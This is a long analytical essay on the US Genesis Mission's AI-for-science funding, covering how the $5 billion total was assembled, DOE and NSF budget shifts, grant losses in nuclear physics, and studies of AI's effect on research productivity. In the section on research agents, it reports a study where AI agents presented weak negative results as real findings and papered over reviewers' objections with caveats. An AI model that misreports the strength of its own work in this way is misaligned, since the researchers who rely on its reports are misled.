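A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, uses AI differently. Physicists calculate how quarks behave by dividing space and time into a grid and generating many possible arrangements of the fields on it, which takes enormous amounts of supercomputer time. In one method that physicists are developing, an AI model proposes arrangements and an exact mathematical test accepts or rejects each one. A poor model then wastes computing time but does not bias the answer. Few other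 fields have such a test. When a model proposes a new battery material, for example, some errors can be found only in a laboratory.

### The $5 billion announcement

On the day of the July selections, the White House reported more than $5 billion in "Federal commitments" to Genesis but did not break the figure down by agency. Some readers mistook it for the value of DOE's grants. Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, reported for example that the 278 projects would share up to $5 billion. That would average about $18 million each, more than the advertised maximum for even a Phase II award.

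The agencies' own announcements account for much of the total. The table relies mainly on AIP for DOE, NASA and the Defense Department; NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026); and *U.S. OSTP and Genesis Mission Updates* (2026) from UIDP, a group that connects universities with companies.

| Source | Amount | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| DOE research awards | over $250 million | Probably existing research budgets |
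| Defense, FY2026 | over $200 million | Already appropriated; at least some from existing programs |
| Defense, FY2027 | over $1.3 billion | Congress had yet to grant it |
| NIH, FY2026 and FY2027 | over $1.2 billion | Partly committed before the announcement, partly planned |
| NSF automated laboratories | $380 million over four years | A program older than Genesis, since enlarged |
| NSF data infrastructure | $83 million | Unclear |
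| NSF datasets | up to $100 million | Offered in a new call for proposals |
| NASA | over $100 million over a few years | The administrator's estimate |
| Federal total | about $3.6 billion | |
| Companies and other partners | over $800 million | Gifts, many in kind |

These federal amounts are about $1.4 billion short of $5 billion. Adding the partners' $800 million, which is not federal money, still leaves a gap of about $600 million. Science Societies' *USDA and NSF launch new AI research initiatives under the Genesis Mission* (2026) also lists the Agriculture Department and the Environmental Protection Agency among the contributors, but their known contributions are mainly data and a planned competition.

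The White House may have reached $5.1 billion by including the December awards and the $1.2 billion DOE had requested for supercomputers and quantum computing. This is a guess, but if it is right, the total includes money that the House committee had already declined to provide.

### Relabeled money and money not yet granted

NIH is the clearest example of existing funding being relabeled as Genesis money. It described its $1.2 billion as "aligned" with the Genesis challenges, and said it had already been investing in those areas and would announce new Bio Genesis grants later. Counting a cancer researcher's existing grant toward Genesis gives the researcher no additional money.

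The Defense Department's $1.5 billion is harder to break down. Its best-defined project is the Digital Biosecurity Forge, a computing system for biological research that the department is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD contributes aerospace, sensor data to federal AI-for-science initiative* reports that the system would receive $30 million in FY2026 and $150 million in FY2027, together about 12 percent of the department's total. MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research Initiative* adds that the department is aligning research in biomanufacturing, health and biosecurity with Genesis, so part of the rest is probably existing work now counted as part of Genesis.

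NSF's largest contribution is a network of 20 automated laboratories that researchers can run over the internet. Through the University of Utah, which will get $20 million over four years, scientists and AI agents anywhere in the country could design an experiment, have the laboratory's machines run it, and analyze the results, according to the university's *U Selected for Elite National Network of AI-driven 'Cloud Laboratories'* (2026). The laboratories chosen so far cover fields from biology to metals and electronics.

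This network fits the Genesis plan for automated research well, but NSF did not create it for Genesis. NSF published the call for proposals, *Test Bed* (2025), in July 2025, and full proposals were due on November 20, four days before Trump signed the order.

The program did grow, however, from the up to $100 million NSF first offered to a final $380 million. Genesis may have led the agency to spend more, but the extra $280 million still has to fit within NSF's budget.

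*Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* gives the investment as $400 million, a rounded-up figure that includes about $20 million from the Astera Institute, a science charity. NSF says Astera will give "upwards of" $20 million, but Moss (2026), in *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science*, says "up to" $20 million.

A new label can also change who gets funded. Stone announced that NSF was encouraging researchers who apply to its existing programs to align their proposals with Genesis. An applicant who studies soil bacteria might add an AI component to improve her chances, even if the program has no more money than last year. Over several years this could shift a good deal of research toward AI without any change in NSF's total budget.

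At least $1.3 billion of the $3.6 billion depended on FY2027 appropriations that Congress had not passed, and part of NIH's share did too. UIDP wrote that Congress had provided only about $300 million for Genesis, and that congressional staff worried the rest would come from programs Congress had already funded.

Michael Kratsios largely confirmed that the $5 billion was not a separate fund. At a House hearing on the day of the announcement, he said it would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. He also said he expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The announcement is therefore better evidence that agencies are shifting money toward AI than that the government is spending more on science. Whether the new awards displaced other grants is a separate dispute,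 which depends mostly on what happened inside the agencies.

### Companies, charities and Japan

Companies and other organizations promised more than $800 million in support through the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members in July included all 17 national laboratories and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. The Department of Energy (2026) said the support included computing credits, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding, but did not say how much was cash.

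Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (the units companies use to charge for their models). IBM offered up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years and will lead one of the DOE-funded projects, according to GovConWire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. These two gifts make up about 11 percent of the total.

Free computing helps with the shortage Gil described, and credits might be almost as useful as cash to a team whose main expense is running AI models. But credits can't pay a student's salary or run an X-ray facility. Companies tend to value such gifts at their normal prices, which can be well above what the computing costs them. They may also gain customers among scientists who build their work around one company's tools. The $800 million is therefore worth less to science than the same amount in grants, and it cannot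 replace most of what the White House wanted to cut.

GovConWire also reports that DOE and Japan began a $1 billion partnership in June, making Japan the mission's first international participant. It does not give each government's share of the cost or the number of years the money would cover. Until those terms are clear, the $1 billion does not belong in a total of American spending.

### Reach and early results

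The award lists are good evidence that Genesis has spread well beyond DOE's own laboratories. In its first year, it reached 142 universities in a single round. But DOE counts an institution as participating whether it leads a project or plays a small part in one. The "all 50 states" in DOE's July headline refers to where applications came from, and the money may not have reached every state.

DOE had announced few finished results by early December 2026. The best known is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that three nuclear weapons laboratories designed with AI and supercomputers and built partly by 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform. In May, scientists successfully tested it twice by dropping it from 32,000 feet over a Utah test range.

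NNSA says it developed the vehicle 15 times more cheaply and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing. The flights are evidence that the design worked, but the savings are harder to judge because NNSA did not publish the costs or name the project it used for comparison. 3D printing alone can save a lot of time on a one-off part, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. The weapons laboratories produced Aires Tide before DOE had chosen any winners from its $293 million call, and its results are weak evidence of how those projects will do.

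Most of those projects have not had time to produce much. A nine-month project that began on the day of the July announcement would end in late April 2027, and many will finish later because DOE had to negotiate terms first. Yet DOE set December 17, 2026, as the deadline for Phase I teams to apply for the larger Phase II grants, about halfway through the work that is supposed to show whether they deserve them. Reviewers will have to rely on early data and promises, which favors teams that had already done much of the work before Genesis began.

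DOE has an unusually good opportunity to find out whether the grants work. The call drew a record response, and some applications that narrowly missed were probably about as good as the weakest winners. DOE could follow both groups for several years and compare the papers they publish, the materials they make and the predictions that hold up in experiments. If these winners did much better, the most likely reason would be the money and computing time.

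## What laboratories and universities report

In March 2026, nuclear physicists funded by DOE learned that most of their research budgets would probably shrink by a third that year. Congress had just given their field $866 million, 5 percent more than in FY2025 and the most it had ever received. The leaders of the American Physical Society's nuclear physics division protested to Congress in a letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, and posted it online on March 31 for colleagues to sign.

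They suggested two reasons for the shortage. Congress had told DOE to prioritize running the field's accelerators, and they thought DOE had interpreted this in a way that left too little for research. Congress had also provided no separate money for Genesis. Some other accounts blamed Genesis for nearly all of the shortage and got the amounts wrong.

### How much DOE moved

Griffin (2026) gave the largest figure, writing in *DOE’s AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants* that DOE was moving nearly 10 percent of the Office of Science's $8.4 billion budget to Genesis. That would be about $840 million, almost three times what DOE offered in its Genesis call. Griffin wrote for Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications. He also dated the announcement to March 4, almost two weeks before DOE opened the call.

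The Biophysical Society's newsletter, *BPS in the Beltway* (2026), gives a more believable version, in which DOE would redirect about 10 percent of the office's existing research budgets. Most of the office's money pays for running and building large facilities, so this is much less than 10 percent of its whole budget. The Energy Sciences Coalition put a proposed FY2027 cut of $890 million at 34 percent of core research funding, which implies a total of about $2.6 billion. A tenth of that is roughly $260 million.

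This is close to the size of the Genesis call, and DOE had other sources for the rest. Sharon Stephenson, who directs physics research at the Office of Science, described the call to accelerator users in May. According to her *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report* (2026), DOE expected to use $293.76 million in "prior and current fiscal year funds", and five offices outside the Office of Science were taking part. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* adds that some Genesis money has come from funds that the national laboratories can spend on research they choose.

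DOE therefore probably moved up to about $260 million, or 3 percent of the Office of Science's budget, from ordinary research programs. The 10 percent figure is more relevant to researchers, because their grants come from the research budgets, not from the money for running accelerators.

### Where the nuclear physics money went

DOE provides more than 95 percent of the country's funding for nuclear physics research. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from DOE's *Science FY 2026 Congressional Justification* and the FY 2027 edition.

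| Nuclear physics | FY2025 | FY2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of a new collider | 110.0 | 155.0 |
| Everything else | 715.6 | 711.1 |
| Total | 825.6 | 866.1 |

The program's whole increase over FY2025 went to construction of the Electron-Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. DOE is building the collider to study the inside of the proton, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Construction funding rose by $45 million, while funding for the rest of the program fell by about $4.5 million.

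Stephenson estimates that in FY2026, running facilities takes $481 million, construction and other projects take $175 million, and research gets $210 million, or 24 percent of the total. A lower research figure, $196 million, circulated in the spring. Almeida (2026) gave that figure in *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, another Granted AI article, and attributed it to an 18 percent cut.

The $196 million figure is about right. In March, two DOE officials put research at 23 percent of the nuclear physics budget (Rameika and Mantica, 2026, *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*). Allowing for rounding, that is between $195 million and $204 million. Stephenson's chart also includes about $10 million for a small-business program and the office's support costs, which may explain most of the difference between her figure and the lower one.

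The 18 percent figure is harder to confirm. It implies that research received about $239 million in FY2025, but DOE's summary tables combine research with facility operations. DOE also leaves the AI money that Congress provided in July 2025 out of the Office of Science's FY2025 total. Counting nuclear physics's share of that money as ordinary research would make the fall look steeper than it was.

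If the 18 percent figure is correct, research lost about $43 million. Only $4.5 million of this can have gone to the collider, so the other $38 million or so must have gone to running facilities and to smaller projects. Almeida describes the 10 percent for Genesis as an additional reduction, which would take another $20 million. On these figures, Genesis caused about a third of the total loss of roughly $63 million.

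Almeida nevertheless wrote that DOE was redirecting the physicists' money to Genesis, which makes the program look like the main cause. The Division of Nuclear Physics was more careful. Its leaders also said they were excited about using AI and wanted the accelerators to run. But they complained that accelerators "cannot run without us", because university researchers design the experiments, build instruments and provide many of the people who keep experiments going around the clock.

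Even before Genesis, DOE also had to choose between funding research and running its facilities, and both were short of money. In a letter about the FY2026 budget, the Energy Sciences Coalition wrote that core research funding across the Office of Science had fallen 8.4 percent in two years, and that current funding covered only 88 percent of operations at the office's 28 facilities.

The White House's FY2027 request would cut nuclear physics research by $62 million, or about 30 percent, according to *DOE Office of Nuclear Physics Report* (Stephenson, 2026). The House committee would give the whole program slightly more than in FY2026, but research would still lose about $10 million because construction funding for the collider would rise again, to $200 million. Even if Genesis took none of the money, a nuclear physicist looking for a grant could be worse off under the House plan than in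 FY2026.

### How a 10 percent cut becomes a 30 percent cut

A fairly small cut can badly hurt groups whose grants are about to end. Suppose a program spends $300 million a year on three-year grants, paid in yearly installments. A third of the grants expire each year, which frees $100 million for renewals and new applicants. The other $200 million goes to groups partway through their work.

If the budget falls by 10 percent, the program has $270 million. Once it has paid the running grants in full, it has only $70 million for the expiring ones, which is 30 percent less than usual. In general, when a program protects its running grants,

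share of renewal money lost = size of the cut × length of a grant in years.

With five-year grants, the same 10 percent cut would take half of the money for renewals.

| Cut to the whole program | Budget | Left for renewals | Renewal money lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $100 million | 0% |
| 10% | $270 million | $70 million | 30% |
| 18% | $246 million | $46 million | 54% |
| 18%, then 10% of what remains | $221 million | $21 million | 79% |
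| One third | $200 million | $0 | 100% |

The accounts from the spring disagreed partly because they were based on different cuts. Almeida wrote that nuclear physicists expected to have "zero" for renewals. That would follow from the one-third cut researchers had heard to expect, but the cuts of 18 and 10 percent he cites would leave about a fifth of the renewal money. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, another article from the same company, Granted AI, put the shortfall at about one third. This is roughly the effect of the Genesis transfer alone, although the article attributes it to both cuts.

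Halfway through the fiscal year, the Division of Nuclear Physics warned that over a third of university groups would lose their funding. This forecast is about what one would expect if grants last three years and DOE renews almost none of those that expire. Stephenson's later estimates give the total for research but not the number of grants DOE renewed, so they don't show how many groups closed. The 843 signatures on the letter show that many people were worried, but the signers were self-selected, and some may have lost nothing.

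How much a group loses depends heavily on when its grant ends. If the example program stays at $270 million, another $100 million in old grants expires the next year. The grants still running then cost only $170 million, because the previous year's winners received less, so the program again has $100 million to award. The groups whose grants ended in the first year take the whole loss, while a physicist whose grant ended a year later might not notice the cut.

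If the program moves the money only once and then returns to $300 million, it has $130 million to award in the second year. In principle it could resume funding every group it had dropped, but by then some students will have left and a postdoctoral researcher may have found a job elsewhere.

Real budgets are more complicated than this. DOE's research total also pays scientists at national laboratories, not all of whom work on three-year grants, and the department could spread the loss by trimming every current grant. It also kept its ordinary call for proposals open during FY2026, so physicists could still apply for grants unrelated to Genesis, although much less money was available.

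### Gil's denial

In an interview published on November 20, 2026, for the program's first anniversary, Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis and described his vision of an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang. Three days later, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil had spent months making the case to Congress for more money.

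The evidence suggests that money left ordinary grant programs, which would contradict Gil if he means that none did. Congress gave Genesis no separate budget for FY2026, and DOE planned to pay for the call partly with that year's funds. The Biophysical Society also reports that DOE officials said funding "may flow back" to researchers through future awards, which implies that it had first been moved elsewhere.

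His case is stronger if he means that the money still funds research. Universities lead most of the Genesis projects that DOE chose in July, and some of the winners are nuclear physicists.

Physicists get a limited number of hours with an accelerator's beam, and they lose many of them to setting up equipment and to faults that spoil a run. Jonas Karthein's team at Texas A&M University is building a digital twin of its experiment to shorten the setup and catch faults early. He expects this to free enough beam time to study rare nuclei that are now out of reach, according to Texas A&M's *Accelerating Science Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These nuclei can help physicists understand how stars and other cosmic events make heavy elements.

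This project is a good example of what Genesis promises, since the team would get more science out of an existing machine. But it is only one project, and it lasts nine months and isn't finished. Nine months of funding cannot replace a lost three-year grant, and a doctoral student needs support for several years. The physicists who win Genesis awards also may not be the ones who lost their grants. A theorist who works without much data has less to offer an AI program than Karthein does.

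Gil's appeals to Congress support part of the physicists' explanation, because DOE would have less reason to draw on research grants if Genesis had its own appropriation. The House committee has so far refused to fund the office that coordinates the program, which makes the funding problem harder for Gil to solve.

The dispute is hard to settle from public records because Congress did not set an amount for Genesis or for nuclear physics grants. Congress did set an amount for geothermal energy, so outsiders could compare it with what DOE offered. DOE offered geothermal grants in early 2026 that included $146.5 million of FY2025 money, but Congress had provided only $118 million, according to AIP's *The Week of March 2, 2026* (2026). Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, whether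 the shift was legal. The geothermal money, however, came from outside the Office of Science.

### The merger of two physics programs

The same week that DOE opened the Genesis call, it announced that it would combine its high energy physics and nuclear physics offices. High energy physics studies the most basic particles and the forces between them, while nuclear physics studies protons, neutrons and the nuclei they form. The two fields have had separate budget requests since the late 1970s and separate offices since the early 2000s, according to McKenzie (2026) in *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*.

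A DOE spokesperson told McKenzie that the changes would leave the Office of Science "best positioned to meet its goals", but the department had not yet said who would lead the new office or how it would handle the budget. By May, Regina Rameika, who had run high energy physics, was in charge of both.

The staff chart in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026) suggests that the office was short of managers. Rameika was also acting head of the old nuclear physics office and of the high energy research division. Another official was acting head of two divisions, and one nuclear physics post was vacant.

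Nuclear physicists had some reason to worry about joining a larger field. High energy physics has $431 million for research in FY2026, about twice as much as nuclear physics, and a single director under pressure could find it easier to move money between the two fields. So far, though, Congress sets a separate total for each, and the White House and the House committee both kept the totals separate for FY2027. The merger did not cause the shortage of nuclear physics grants, which began with the FY2026 spending plan.

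Nuclear physicists were left with less of a voice inside DOE. They had already lost their own advisory committee in September 2025, when DOE replaced six committees with one. The old nuclear science committee dated from 1977 and wrote the field's long-range plans, according to AIP. DOE has asked the new committee how the Office of Science should prioritize its resources to speed up the use of AI, and how proposed facilities would support Genesis.

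When DOE announced new offices for fusion and for AI and quantum research in November 2025, Adrian Cho reported that scientists feared it would create them from parts of the Office of Science. That had not happened by March 2026, when the old fusion program was still on the Office of Science's organization chart, though McKenzie could not establish whether any of the program's work had moved.

Rameika and Stephenson end their presentations by saying that budgets "have not matched" the scenarios behind the two fields' long-term plans, which makes those plans hard to carry out. The fields had set their priorities expecting more money. DOE has kept most of the construction projects, so it has to make up the shortfall elsewhere, and research grants are among the easiest things to postpone.

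### Slow awards and missing leaders at NSF

The number of grants is the best evidence of harm at NSF. By mid-April 2026 the agency had made about a fifth of its usual number of awards, even though Congress had kept its budget nearly flat. The count is hard to dispute, but in April it was evidence only of delay, because NSF still had five months to spend the money.

Later in the year, AIP reported that physics had seen a smaller drop in new grants than other fields in NSF's mathematics and physical sciences directorate. The decline therefore continued beyond the spring and reached several fields that Genesis draws on. An agency can make fewer grants without spending less, by making larger awards or paying for several years at once, but this does not help university groups that did not get a grant.

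NSF also lost much of its leadership. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, had already left when the White House dismissed all 24 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, on April 24. Board members serve staggered six-year terms so that no president can replace them all at once. The Biophysical Society urged Congress to reinstate them. It is hard to say how many grants the dismissals delayed, if any, because the slowdown had begun months earlier. But NSF had fewer senior people to coordinate its training and computing programs with DOE, as it had promised to do.

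DOE also canceled existing grants, an issue Deborah Ross raised at the December 2025 hearing. This broke a promise to the groups that held them, whereas the nuclear physicists lost a renewal that they had hoped for but DOE had not promised. The difference may matter little to a student whose position disappears.

### Staff at the laboratories

Laboratories began preparing for cuts before Congress had decided on any. Fermilab and Argonne, both near Chicago, offered employees voluntary buyouts after the White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by about 14 percent in FY2026, according to WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop*. Fermilab, which has more than 2,000 employees, called the offer proactive.

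Congress then rejected that cut, but anyone who had accepted a buyout was already gone. A budget request can therefore do harm without becoming law. Staff losses at Argonne would directly affect Genesis, because the laboratory is the site for two of the program's planned supercomputers and leads its consortium for AI models. However, the buyout offers alone don't show that anyone left. The laboratories might also have wanted fewer people for other reasons, since DOE was changing its research priorities at the same time.

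The larger job-loss figures are mostly forecasts. FAS reported that the national laboratories would plan to lay off 3,000 or more people if the FY2026 request became law. The heaviest losses would have been at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado, which faced a proposed cut of 72 percent and might have laid off up to a third of its staff. That laboratory is funded mainly by DOE's energy efficiency office, not the Office of Science. Congress did not accept the request, so the 3,000 figure reflects the layoffs the White House was willing to risk rather than jobs actually lost.

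DOE's staff figures do not yet show whether its nuclear physics program has shrunk. The program supports more than 1,400 scientists with doctorates and 720 graduate students, according to both the March presentation and Stephenson's in June. These figures probably describe an earlier year, since they stayed the same while researchers were expecting a deep cut. The same figures for FY2027 would make any reduction clear.

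### Students

By contrast, NSF awarded 2,599 graduate research fellowships in 2026, the most in the program's history, according to the Biophysical Society. That was 73 percent more than the 1,500 awarded in 2025. The society gave the increase as 42 percent in its newsletter, apparently because it divided the difference by the 2026 total instead of the 2025 total.

The record class is good news for Genesis, particularly because the last 500 fellowships went disproportionately to students in fields such as AI and quantum science. But it partly makes up for a very small class the year before, and the two average about 2,050 students, well below the previous record of 2,554 in 2023. Most of the students NSF pays for are not on fellowships. Many are paid from their professors' research grants, so a slow year for grants can reduce the number of places for students even when the fellowship program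 grows.

The fellowships also depend on the annual budget. NSF is paying for the new class with FY2026 money and has begun to look into partnerships with companies for later classes. A company that helps pay would probably favor students in the fields where it hires. That might suit Genesis, which needs people trained in AI, but it would do less to support the nuclear physicists and ecologists whose measurements the models require.

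The University of North Carolina computer science department that Liu described is a single case, and it began limiting recruitment in 2024. A department already short of money is less able to absorb a lost grant, so a cut that a richer department could survive might leave it with even fewer students. Enrollment figures from many departments, before and after 2025, would show how common such losses are.

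## Studies of whether AI can make up for less money

Later in April 2026, Darío Gil said the White House's proposed cuts would not derail American work on cutting-edge technology, according to Semafor's *US top fusion CEO says Washington losing race to China* (2026). He reasoned that AI was making research more efficient and that more private capital was covering the gap. He added that the Genesis Mission's budget would grow.

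Earlier that month Gil had said that the program would need more money from Congress, and in June he asked for more research money in general. He may have meant that science could get through the cuts but would do better without them. For that to be true, AI would have to raise the output of each remaining dollar enough to offset the lost ones, and private funders would have to pay for the kinds of work the government drops. He was also talking only about cutting-edge technology, so he could be right about fusion and quantum computing even if atmospheric science suffered.

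### How long AI would take to offset a cut

Doubling research productivity in ten years, which is DOE's goal, takes growth of about 7.2 percent a year. Suppose that output equals money times productivity, and that a budget falls once by a fraction c and then keeps up with inflation. Yearly output is back at its old level after t years, when

(1 − c) × 2^(t/10) = 1, so t = 10 × log₂(1 / (1 − c)).

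The 13 percent cut proposed for the Office of Science would take about two years to offset, and the 55 percent cut proposed for NSF would take about eleven and a half. Even if NSF's researchers doubled their productivity in ten years, as scheduled, they would produce 10 percent less in the tenth year than they did before the cut (0.45 × 2 = 0.9).

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | 13% cut | 55% cut |
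|---|---|---|
| Productivity doubles every 10 years | 2 years | 11.5 years |
| It doubles every 20 years | 4 years | 23 years |
| It doubles every 10 years in half of the research and stays the same in the rest | 4 years | 18 years |
| It doubles every 10 years, but costs rise 3% a year and the budget does not | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| It doubles in 10 years and then stops rising | 2 years | never |

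These are the times until yearly output recovers. Making up the research lost before then takes longer, about four years for the smaller cut and almost 21 for the larger one, even if productivity keeps doubling every ten years.

The gains may also be uneven. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, Gil applies the goal of doubling productivity to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", but the federal government funds only about a fifth of that. Even if federally funded research did not improve at all, the country could reach the goal if the productivity of all other research rose to about 2.2 times its current level. Drug and software companies could account for most of the gain, which would help the economy but not nuclear physicists whose grants had ended.

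A more basic problem is that counting the years until a cut is offset compares the future with 2026, not with what the same AI could do on a full budget. On the same assumptions, an Office of Science with 13 percent less money would produce 13 percent less every year than a fully funded one with identical AI, and would never catch up. Rising productivity is therefore a reason to think science can survive a cut, but it doesn't justify making one. The better AI gets, the more research is lost to the same cut. If productivity doubles by the tenth year, the $1.11 billion that the White House wanted to take from the office would then buy as much research as $2.22 billion buys now.

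That would change if the money saved by the cut funded the AI, but the White House planned to fund AI and quantum computing with money taken from hydrogen projects.

### AlphaFold and the supply of data

Perhaps the weakest assumption is that a budget cut does not affect productivity growth. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, is a good test of this assumption because few AI tools have saved scientists more work. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, note that AlphaFold learned from known structures and spares researchers much of the expense of determining new ones by experiment.

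The known structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which began at DOE's Brookhaven laboratory in 1971. Biologists worked out these structures largely with public money, and many of them used X-ray facilities that DOE runs. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold, the database held about 170,000 structures. If governments had cut structural biology in 1990 because they expected computers to predict the shapes soon, AlphaFold would have had far less training data.

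AlphaFold also supports Gil in one respect, because its data already exist and biologists can keep using the model even if the programs that paid for the data shrink. Cuts do the most harm to AI in fields that don't yet have a database. Among the Genesis challenges, those probably include battery materials and water supply, where the models need measurements that nobody has made. If losing such data halved productivity growth, a 13 percent cut would take four years to offset instead of two (second row of the table), and if it stopped that growth, output would never recover.

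### What AI has done for scientists so far

Hao and colleagues, whose study *Nature* accepted, looked for the effects of AI in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. The papers cover biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to read titles and abstracts and identify papers that used AI, and had experts check a sample of its labels. About 311,000 papers, or 0.75 percent, used AI.

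Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Young scientists who used it led projects 1.4 years sooner. A threefold gain, taken at face value, is more than DOE's goal.

Some of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI. Well-funded laboratories can more easily afford to try new methods, and they publish more anyway. The study's definition of an AI user may also inflate the gap. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published at least one paper using AI, and prolific scientists have more chances to do so. If AI papers were distributed at random, a scientist with one paper would have a 0.75 percent chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31 percent chance. The advantage persisted when the team compared scientists with similar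 early careers, which makes it more likely that AI contributed, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

They also found that teams using AI were 19 percent smaller, which is closer to what Gil needs, because smaller teams cost less. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, estimate that 54 percent of federal money for nondefense research goes to labor. If labor costs fell in line with team size, a project would cost about 10 percent less, which would not quite cover the Office of Science cut. The true saving would be lower, because junior scientists, who earn the least, made up most of the difference in team size. AI teams had 31 percent fewer junior scientists and 11 percent fewer established ones. If AI caused the difference, laboratories would save some money but train fewer potential project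 leaders.

The study's best-known result is that AI narrows the range of topics in science. Hao and colleagues used another language model to place papers on a map, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how much of the map a random batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.6 percent less than batches of other papers. The difference was small, but it appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of some 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, so more groups may have been working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

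AI research clustered where data were plentiful. A topic's popularity and its priority among funders made almost no difference. DOE can therefore influence where AI is useful by paying for measurements, as with the RNA database, or by ending them, as the White House proposed for clouds. Without new cloud data, scientists who use AI would have one more reason to study something else.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to disagree with the narrowing result. It links AI to more novel papers and more citations, especially when researchers adapted the methods to their own field instead of using them unchanged. Both studies could be right, since each paper might combine ideas in an unusual way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same few areas. Both studies rely on publication records, which can measure novelty and influence only indirectly. Neither includes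 the cost of the research, so neither measures productivity in DOE's sense.

A field experiment could provide better evidence by giving an AI tool to some laboratories but not others and comparing their output. The most widely discussed study of this kind, from 2024, reported that AI helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

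### Whether agents can replace researchers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller but more controlled test. They used the questions from two unpublished machine learning papers so that an agent could not look up the answers. They gave the agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, more credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

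Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents did all the engineering without help and tried ideas close to those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

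Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because ordinary peer review is erratic. When a major machine learning conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since the test.

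The result is a weak objection to Genesis itself, because DOE plans to have scientists supervise its agents, but a stronger one to treating agents as substitutes for scientists. If agents can do the engineering but cannot tell when an experiment is too weak, the researchers left after the proposed cuts could each run more experiments but would also have more results to check.

### Mathematics

AI has done far better in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the result. A percentage gain in productivity is a poor measure of this result, because mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for 80 years.

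Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof. A model can therefore try thousands of proofs and discard the failures at little cost, but researchers can't do the same with battery materials. Even in mathematics, models build on what people have already published.

Applied mathematics also gets less than 1 percent of the Office of Science's budget, $75 million of $8.25 billion. Even if AI did all of that work for free, DOE would save far less than the White House wanted to cut. Most of the office's money goes to work that involves physical equipment, which people still have to run even when AI saves them time.

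### Who could replace federal money

Companies could afford to replace the funding the White House wanted to cut. The proposed cuts to the Office of Science and NSF total about $5.9 billion. NCSES estimates that business funding for R&D grew by $17 billion after inflation between 2023 and 2024, nearly three times as much.

But 99 percent of business R&D funding supports work done by businesses, according to NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026). Universities, which do about half of the country's basic research, get most of their research money from sources other than businesses.

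| Who paid for university research, FY2024 | Share of $118 billion |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 55% |
| Universities' own funds | 26% |
| Nonprofit organizations | 6% |
| Businesses | 5% |
| State and local governments | 5% |

The business share is about $5.9 billion. To replace the $4.8 billion that NSF would lose, companies would have to increase their support for universities by roughly 80 percent. This comparison is rough because some NSF money goes to recipients other than universities. Nothing suggests that companies plan an increase that large.

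Whether a company would take over research that the government stops funding also depends on the kind of research. According to FASEB, the federal government spent $58.8 billion on basic research in 2024. Companies spent nearly as much, but basic research is only about 6 percent of their R&D, compared with 24 percent of federal R&D. More than half of federal research money in the physical sciences, the geosciences and mathematics goes to basic work. Private R&D is concentrated in software, drugs, electronics and vehicles, so a company might well take over a dropped AI or biology project but would have much less reason to take over one on neutrinos.

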